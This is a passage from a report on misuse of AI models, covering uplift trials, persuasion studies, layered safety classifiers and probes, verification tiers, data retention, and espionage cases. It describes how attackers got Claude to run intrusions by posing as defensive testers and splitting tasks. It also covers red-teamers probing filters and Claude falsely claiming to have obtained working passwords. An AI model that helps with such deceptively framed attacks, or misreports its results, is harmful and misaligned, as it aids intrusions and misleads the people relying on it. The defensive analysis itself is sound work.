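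Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold. It based this judgement on many small pieces of evidence, including the impressions of experts who used the model, rather than on one decisive trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives reason for caution about such impressions. Before it began, specialists and successful forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

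When evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a version for general use, Fable 5.1, with extra restrictions in biology, and another, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Such precautions deny honest biologists some useful answers, but they are reasonable because a trial of 153 people could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success, and the harm from too few safeguards could be irreversible.

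### Persuasion, where measurement is easier

Researchers who study persuasion can measure the real outcome, because changing a volunteer's mind about a policy is fairly harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a series of experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford and analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic instead.

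AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Debaters who then spent about eight more hours studying the AI's methods still trailed it by 4.1 points. The estimates are precise, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points for the lead over elite debaters, because each group held about a thousand conversations and the outcome was a score for every conversation, not a count of rare successes.

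The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. A website that limited the length and speed of messages might therefore remove much of an AI's advantage in a single conversation, but it would do less against an operator who runs thousands of slow conversations at once.

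In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI by 21.3 pence. This result is more relevant to fraud than the policy results are, although giving away a small bonus is very different from sending a stranger one's savings.

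Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A political campaign would therefore have to repeat its conversations or hold them close to the vote. Fading matters much less in fraud, because the victim has already paid.

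These experiments did not directly measure uplift, since they compared AI with people rather than people who had AI with people who did not. But an unskilled operator could let the model write every message. The operator would then get the AI's result, which was more than twice as persuasive as the 4.7 points a random person achieved. Participants were also paid to stay in the conversation, typically for 14 minutes, so the experiments did not test whether AI can win people's attention, which scammers have to do first.

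### From volunteers to attackers

A laboratory trial takes so long that its results describe old models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the end. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the frontier by three or four months in general ability. If the lag is the same in biology, then before the results appeared, anyone could probably have downloaded a model equivalent to those available at the start of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. The rate for the internet group will stay useful for longer, as a record of what novices could do without AI. Later researchers could compare new models with it, but they might mistake some other difference between the trials for an effect of the model. They may have to accept that risk because people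 who work without AI are becoming harder to find.

Volunteers also differ from attackers, in ways that made the volunteers' task easier in some respects and harder in others. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related subject. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might have to build. But they could not ask an expert for advice or study at home, they stopped after eight weeks, and a failed experiment had few consequences for them. An attacker with a strong motive could keep going for years. It is therefore hard to say whether the trial's success rates are too high or too low for attackers. The ratio between the groups' success rates may be a better guide, but only if models help about as much with the steps the trial left out as with those it included.

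The average may also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose one novice in twenty is unusually good at working with AI, and a model raises their chance of success from 20% to 80%. If the model does nothing for anyone else, and the overall success rate without it is 6.6%, the overall rate with it is 9.6%. A trial would show that the success rate rose by a factor of about 1.45, but the whole increase would come from people whose chance had quadrupled. If these people are also more likely to attempt an attack, the average would badly understate the risk.

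Hong and colleagues looked for groups who gained more from the model, such as people with prior experience of biology or AI, and found none. They could check only the cell culture task, because too few people had succeeded at the harder ones, so they could have missed a small group of exceptional users. Anthropic's evidence is mixed. Several experts who tried Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in fields they knew least about, although one suspected that people simply miss errors outside their own field. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it helped users more if they already knew more. The persuasion experiments could study individuals properly because each persuader held several conversations. No person in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI. Laboratory trials could copy this design by giving each participant many short tasks, some with the model and some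 without, but short tasks would not resemble a months-long project.

Publishing a trial can also help attackers. A detailed report may reveal which steps defeat most novices and where a model's advice is unreliable, so an attacker would know where to seek other help. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and 24 sample conversations but withheld the other conversations. They did this partly to protect participants' privacy and partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled by how well they persuaded people.

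Secrecy also makes results harder to verify. Other researchers cannot check a result if they know neither the task nor how the markers scored it, and a developer could use security as an excuse to conceal a weak trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report at least what their trial did and did not have the statistical power to show. They can do this by giving the number of participants, the number who succeeded in each group, and the smallest effect the trial could have detected, none of which would help anyone make a weapon.

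## Screening use on a provider's own service

Capability tests and uplift trials cannot identify the people who misuse a model. Once a model is offered to the public, these people are a tiny minority among very many honest users. To find them, providers screen what passes through their own computers, usually in layers. Automated checks that need little computation examine everything, checks that need more examine whatever the first ones flag, and people read a small remainder.

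### Filters on each request and response

The first layer is a classifier that reads requests, responses or both. A classifier that reads only the request can act before the model responds, but it has to predict what the response will contain. One that reads only the response may misclassify it because it lacks the context of the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer classifiers, which read the two together and keep checking while the model writes, so they can stop a response partway through.

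*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the filters. Anthropic wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and used AI to generate training examples from it. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that both increases made the system less practical to deploy.

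OpenAI screens for dangerous biology content in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a monitor that needs more compute judges whether answering would be dangerous. The classifier also flags students revising for biology exams, but this does little harm because the only consequence is a second check. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that the monitor for o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that blocked every question would score 100%. It also excludes users who try again after a refusal, for whom OpenAI relied partly on human monitoring.

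### Probes that read the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a stands for the activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Anthropic trains its probe on totals averaged over 16 tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

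A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. But a firm that builds a product on another company's API can't use a probe, because it never receives the activations.

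Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed error rates. It compares probes with Gemini models instructed to judge whether a request would help a cyberattack.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, honest security work | Misses, single requests | Misses, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
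| Simple probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

The improved probe caught single malicious requests as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was much worse at catching longer conversations that gradually turn malicious. All four classifiers raised far more false alarms about honest security work than about ordinary programming, because a defender testing a flaw asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

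Some of this difference is deliberate. A probe produces a score, and the provider decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. To set that threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on honest security work. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and ordinary requests are extremely common. This is sensible for the service as a whole, but it puts most of the inconvenience on security professionals.

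### A second model for suspicious cases

A provider can use a slower, more accurate check if it applies it to only a small share of traffic. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, trained as a classifier. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to check every exchange with a language model.

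Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack the system. A serious failure meant that one approach drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous generation of filters. The lower rate is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for better security is therefore weaker than the evidence for lower cost.

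Kramár and colleagues instead accept the probe's judgement when its score is very high or very low, and send the uncertain cases in between to a Gemini model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. The combination can cost about one-fiftieth as much as sending every request to Flash.

### Why most alarms are false

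Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. The share of flagged conversations that really are malicious is called precision. It depends on the base rate (b), which is the share of all conversations that are malicious, as well as on the filter's catch rate (c) and false-alarm rate (f):

precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of them flags 990. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, that adds about 100,000 false alarms. The filter flags about 101,000 conversations in total, and only about 1% of them are malicious.

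A second, independent stage examines those 101,000 conversations. If it catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags 891 malicious conversations and about 1,000 honest ones, which raises precision to 47%. It also misses 99 malicious conversations, in addition to the 10 that the first stage missed.

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, which providers know only roughly.

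| Malicious conversations per 100 million | Flagged by both stages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1,090 | 8% |
| 1,000 | About 1,890 | 47% |
| 10,000 | About 9,910 | 90% |

The same filters could therefore be excellent on one of a provider's services and nearly useless on another. Falling precision may even be good news, if the cause is that attackers have left.

It is also optimistic to assume that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. The first filter's false alarms include conversations with engineers testing their own networks and toxicologists asking about poisons, which are likely to confuse the second stage too. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of honest security requests. If the second stage flagged the same share of the 100,000 false alarms, it would pass on 14,000 honest conversations along with the 891 malicious ones, and precision would be 6%.

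Providers can reduce this problem by combining classifiers that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate language model agreed less closely than scores from two separate language models, which helps explain why combining a probe with a language model is stronger. But they measured agreement on attempted attacks, so the finding is evidence that the probe and the language model miss different attacks. It does not establish that they raise different false alarms.

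The 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's system is easy to misread for the same reason. On 100 million queries, it would mean 50,000 refusals. Some of these could be correct, so the rate is not strictly a false-alarm rate. But if 1,000 of the 100 million queries were malicious, at least 98% of the refusals would affect honest users, even if the system refused every malicious query.

### Reviewing accounts over time

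Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers still routinely get past developers' safeguards, and determined users can evade screening that examines one conversation at a time. Some misuse also can't be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Reviewers looking for an espionage or extortion campaign therefore need to see how the tasks fit together.

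Looking at whole accounts can make weak evidence useful. Suppose a million honest users each have 100 conversations, and 50 attackers each have 20. Because the attackers' requests look ordinary, a filter flags only 30% of their conversations, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If the provider investigated every flag, it would find about 300 malicious conversations among 100,000 honest ones, a precision of 0.3%. If it instead reviewed only accounts with at least three flags, it would review about 48 of the 50 attackers and 150 honest users, a precision of 24% with the same filter.

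This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is wrong for people whose work resembles an attack. An honest security engineer who sets off the filter 6.7% of the time, the rate for Google's improved probe, would collect about seven flags in 100 conversations, while the average attacker in the example collects six. The provider can't tell the two apart by counting flags, so it needs to know something about the person.

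Human reviewers are the last layer. They can read a long exchange in context and notice that an apparent attack is a classroom exercise, but they are slow, so the automated layers serve partly to reduce the number of conversations they have to read. At five minutes each, the 101,000 conversations that the first filter flags would take about 8,400 hours to review, or more than a thousand working days. The 1,900 that remain after an independent second stage would take about 160 hours, which four people could manage in a week.

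Reviewers make mistakes too, but no provider appears to have published an error rate for them. They probably miss more misuse when nearly everything they read is harmless. A provider could test this by adding known cases of misuse to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers notice. If a reviewer thinks a case is real misuse, investigators can look for related accounts and decide whom to tell.

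### When to block, log or ask for identification

The misuse-use tradeoff also applies when a provider decides what an alarm should trigger. In the example, the first filter flags about 101 honest conversations for every malicious one. Blocking all the flagged conversations makes sense only if the average misuse does more than about 101 times as much harm as the average honest answer does good. An independent second stage lowers the ratio of honest to malicious conversations to about 1.1.

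A provider can reasonably block a request for help with a biological weapon on weak evidence, because the possible harm is so large. If someone asks for a suspicious marketing email, the provider would usually do better to answer, log the exchange and see whether a pattern develops. Logging doesn't stop the first harmful answer, so it suits misuse that needs many requests or causes repairable damage.

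Providers also have options between answering and refusing. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, in which the model tries to give as much help as it safely can rather than guess the user's intent. It might explain in general terms how a type of attack works but leave out the details needed to carry one out. Anthropic can send sensitive questions to a less capable model, so an honest user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Fable 5 passes some cyber, biology and chemistry queries to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions.

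These options are of little use to a professional who needs the full, dangerous answer. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the cyber activities it blocks by default into those with little or no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, and dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Attackers exploit vulnerabilities to break in, while defenders do it to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic let defenders apply for permission to do dual-use work.

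In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to continue with his security work and directed him to an application form. Anthropic approved him for dual-use activities a few days after he registered. That delay is tolerable for planned research, but would be serious for someone dealing with a break-in.

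In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
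| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids and interbank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations also provide their registration details. The higher tiers require stronger evidence. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

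Even for verified users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. It also keeps its biology safeguards in place, because qualifications in computer security are not evidence that someone should get help with pathogens.

Verified accounts are attractive to thieves, so the programme also imposes security requirements. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks, use devices the organisation controls, and protect logins with a phishing-resistant method. Approved firms need separate permission to use the model on behalf of clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers give the model their own instructions, because this would give access to people nobody had checked.

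These checks establish who someone is but not what they intend, so an employee of a respectable firm can pass them and still attack a rival. But verification probably lowers the share of malicious users in the group, and an attacker who has shown a passport has more reason to fear getting caught. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data, so it can withdraw access if it finds abuse.

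Verification also excludes some honest people. An independent researcher can't obtain Red Team Access, however skilled, and someone in a country with unreliable records may struggle to get verified. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or repurpose it. It also warns that its filters may still block permitted work after approval.

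### What providers keep, and which customers are exempt

A provider can compare conversations over time only if somebody stores them. OpenAI keeps records of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Since June 2026, Anthropic has stored conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, under a rule set out in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule overrode agreements under which some organisations had paid for a service that stored nothing. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log the reviewers can't alter tracks each access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

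A thirty-day retention period is a compromise. It would probably be long enough for a provider to connect the stages of the phishing campaign that Microsoft described, whose operators began studying their targets 10 to 15 days in advance. But the provider could miss a group that spreads its work over several months, unless an early request triggered an alert and the provider kept the evidence.

Many businesses objected to any retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that only certain people may lawfully see, and each new company that stores it means more contracts and audits. Such customers often have zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. The provider's real-time filters still check their requests, but until 2026 OpenAI's filters examined each of these customers' interactions separately, so they could not recognise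 a pattern that developed over several.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) proposes a way round this called Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The records stay on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but can't read the conversations. The customer receives the full alert and can share more with OpenAI, for example to appeal against a suspension.

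Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. The Stack reports that enterprise customers had been reluctant to accept the earlier retention policy. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks. Software analyses records in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers could use its publicly available Fable models without retention in November 2026 while they waited for the new system.

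Leaving the review to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose login has been stolen has a strong reason to investigate, and its staff know which projects are legitimate. It works less well if the customer is the culprit or wants to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's approach gives the provider a little more independence, since it can suspend a customer based on the category and severity alone. But it would have to do so without reading the evidence, and false alarms are common enough to make that uncomfortable.

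Both companies can withdraw these privileges. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate a severe risk, and to have people read the content its classifiers flag. It promises written notice first, which is fair to honest customers but would also warn anyone misusing the model. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review whatever the customer's settings, because the law requires it to report such material.

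A provider can also study use in aggregate, without trying to identify anyone. Software could remove names from conversations, write a short summary of each and group similar summaries. Analysts would see the description and size of each group but none of the conversations. If a group about cloning voices grew tenfold in a month, the provider would know to build a filter for voice fraud. To protect privacy, the provider would hide groups below some minimum size, but a minimum of 1,000 accounts would also hide a 50-account operation. Aggregate analysis is therefore better at discovering new kinds of misuse than at finding the people responsible.

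### The surveillance objection

Screening requires a company to examine everybody's conversations to find a few malicious ones. At the base rate in the example, 99,999 of every 100,000 are innocent. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and some may stop asking if they think a stranger could read the question. A system built to find people making weapons could also be used to search for dissidents or a journalist's sources, and changing what its filters look for would be much easier than building them was.

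Outsiders may also seek access to stored conversations. According to OpenAI, the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a lawsuit asked a court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely because it might contain evidence for their case. OpenAI called this an overreach and opposed it. A provider can't hand over conversations it never stored, but if it stores them and promises to delete them after 30 days, a court could stop it from doing so.

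Defenders of monitoring can reply that software does nearly all the screening, and that a hosted model has to process every request anyway. This only partly answers the worry about strangers reading conversations, because the software selects conversations for them to read. Access logs and short retention periods reduce the risk of abuse by employees, but they don't prevent a government or new management from changing the rules.

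A better argument for monitoring is that without it, providers may refuse more requests. A provider that can't look at patterns over time has to judge each request on its own, and will probably block more of the dual-use questions that honest people ask. Monitoring lets it restrict accounts that behave suspiciously and leave other users alone. This argument is most persuasive for models that could help cause severe harm. Anthropic accordingly applies its retention rule for businesses only to its most capable models, although its consumer services already kept conversations.

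The newest privacy protections also go mainly to large organisations. Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are for business customers, who can negotiate and have staff to review alerts. The demand in the lawsuit affected people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including paying subscribers, but not customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or those with zero retention. So someone asking about a medical diagnosis at home has less protection than a bank employee drafting a memo. Individuals can't easily run their own storage, but a provider could still show its staff only an alert's category and severity until a second check confirmed the alarm.

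Providers could help people judge the intrusion by publishing how many conversations their staff open and how many of those turn out to be malicious. In the example with two independent stages, reviewers would read about 1,000 honest conversations out of 100 million. If both stages tended to wrongly flag the same conversations, reviewers would read about 14,000. Many people might accept the first number but object to the second. Publishing these figures would not show an attacker how to avoid the filters.

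## Investigating suspected misuse and deciding whom to tell

When a reviewer decides that a flagged conversation is probably real misuse, the provider knows about only one account and a few requests. Investigators then try to find out who is behind the account, whether they have other accounts, and whom they have already harmed. The findings largely determine whom the provider should warn.

### From a lead to a closed case

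Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work of the company's investigation team into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A lead can come from automated tools, from staff who enforce the company's rules, from partner organisations, or from public sources such as a security firm's blog. Outside leads are valuable because an attacker whose requests all look harmless may never set off a filter.

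Investigators then work out what the user was trying to do and look for related accounts, which might share a payment card or phone number or send nearly identical instructions. A single link proves little, since everyone in an office may use the same internet address, so investigators look for several links. Next, they identify the people responsible, which is called attribution. A provider can stop an attack on a hospital without knowing who is behind it, but a government must identify those responsible before it can prosecute them or impose sanctions.

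The provider usually bans the accounts to disrupt the operation. It can then use what it learned to train its classifiers and tighten its rules, and share the findings with others.

Delaying a ban allows some harm but can prevent more. Suppose a group uses ten accounts to break into one company a day, and investigators know of only one of the accounts. If they ban it immediately, the group loses a tenth of its capacity until it opens a replacement, and learns that somebody is watching. If they take five days to find the other nine and then ban all ten, the group breaks into five more companies in the meantime. But if it then needs a month to recover, the delay prevents about thirty break-ins. Investigators can also warn the five companies while they wait. Waiting would be much harder to defend if the likely harm were a death.

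### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. It published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It called the group behind the activity GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for groups that misuse AI.

The operators had told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. They split the attack into small tasks that looked like routine technical work. People chose the targets, and Claude scanned networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

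The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and afterwards improved its classifiers. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

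Several security specialists were unconvinced. Anthropic had not named any victims, set out the evidence for its attribution, or published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without threat intelligence that anyone could verify. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

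The 80 to 90% figure is especially hard to assess because it depends on whether one counts requests, hours or decisions. Choosing a target takes one decision and hardly any time, but the rest of the operation depends on it. The critics showed that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account, but they didn't show that it was wrong. AISI's tests in April 2026, in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network unaided, make the general claim easier to believe, but they involved a much later model and can't confirm what happened in 2025.

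### GTG-20006

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more elaborate espionage operation. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Because the operators used Claude at every stage, investigators could follow the operation from the choice of targets to the sorting of hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

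The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, which hosted malware. By combining hotel records with data from guests' devices, the group could identify people connected with Ukraine. It also used device-code phishing, the sign-in trick from the campaign Microsoft described, in an operation that stole email from at least eight organisations.

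The group used AI agents to watch for signs that security products had recognised its malware, then alter and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. The people involved mostly refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that new detections used to slow attackers down but may now, "at least in theory", take more effort for defenders to create than for attackers to evade. It doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often one failed, so the size of the attackers' advantage is unclear.

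The published evidence is stronger than it was for GTG-1002. Anthropic names the malware and provides indicators of compromise, so possible victims can search for them. Microsoft had also described the hotel method in July 2026. This corroborates how the group got into people's devices, but not how much of the work AI did, because only Anthropic could read the conversations.

### Working out who is responsible

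Anthropic based its attribution of GTG-20006 on several clues. One operator, who used the name JackPoterz, spoke Russian. The group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. The findings were also consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets are probably better evidence than the language or methods. Many criminals speak Russian and anyone can copy a published method, but few ordinary criminals would spend days studying the parts list of a drone's vision system.

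OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), contains a smaller example. Several accounts drafted emails from the supposed staff of a Hong Kong consultancy to American officials and policy analysts. But the users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China, rather than the traditional ones used in Hong Kong, and were active mostly during mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China. It didn't claim that the government controlled them, and the evidence wouldn't have supported that claim.

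AI makes some older clues less useful. Investigators used to suspect a state when an attack was sophisticated, but Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign. One team it investigated, which included two undergraduates, had targeted about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Conversations with a model can supply new clues, because people tell it things they would never put in a phishing email. According to OpenAI, a few workers at scam centres in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

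Investigators can also mistake a victim for the attacker. Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a long password tied to a paying customer. If someone steals the key, the thief's activity appears under that customer's name. For a month, one French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a campaign against European political parties and media, rotating the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

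### What a ban achieves

When an attacker is using a stolen key, the provider needs to cancel the key and tell its owner rather than close the account, which would punish the wrong company. It also needs to act quickly. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A group that runs its own accounts can replace any that are closed by opening more. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an extreme example that didn't involve hacking. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. At the peak they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account, which could pass for a busy software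 company's usage. Closing one account would have removed about 0.03% of the traffic.

Bans still slow attackers down and cost them money, especially where a new account requires proof of identity. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic reported involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was about copying a model's outputs. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with greatly limiting harmful cyber work. That may be right, but the reported cases include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

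A ban also ends the provider's view of the attacker, who may switch to an open-weight model.

### The part of an operation one company sees

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model, and it found this out only because the user came back.

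The user's reports described a much larger effort, which they called "cyber special operations", to silence critics of the Chinese government. It involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI had seen all this through one account. Its investigators searched the internet for hashtags the user had mentioned and found matching posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, but hardly anyone had looked at them. That might mean the campaign failed, but OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence was probably incomplete because, according to the user, social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

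OpenAI had a similar problem with a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. It could see the scammers' drafts, translations and daily reports, which suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't verify those figures. The advertisements ran on social media, most of the conversations took place on Telegram, and victims paid through banks and digital wallets. Each of these companies could have checked a different part of the scam.

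### Sharing findings with companies and victims

Before a provider shares its findings, it has to consider what each recipient could do with them.

| Whom the provider tells | What they can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Lock out the intruder, change passwords, warn their own customers | They mistake the warning for a scam |
| Rival developers | Look for the same group on their own services | One company's mistake gets an honest user banned everywhere |
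| Security firms | Add the malware to their products, find other victims | Details leak to the attackers |
| Police | Combine the warning with their own records, visit, arrest | An innocent person faces questioning or worse |
| The public | Recognise the method | Attackers learn from it |

Victims usually have the strongest claim to be told, since a provider reading an attacker's plans may know about a break-in before the target does. A target that has never dealt with the provider may be more likely to believe a warning from a national computer emergency response team.

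Rival developers sometimes need to be warned within hours. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, that found a way to steal keys from an AI company and then tried it, with small changes, on about thirty others in four days. A quick warning from an early target might have helped the rest.

AI companies can share such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. OpenAI (2025) lists the forum among its industry partnerships. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. A member can therefore warn the others about a new way round safeguards before attackers try it on them. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the forum had only six members at the time, so most of the thirty companies would have been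 outside it.

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) could reach more organisations. These centres collect reports from companies in one industry and send warnings to the others, often without revealing who supplied the information. Financial firms in the United States have had one since 1999. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It could warn hospitals and water companies, which will never join a group of AI developers. But a centre designed for critical infrastructure might have little use for a report about a romance scam or a possible gunman.

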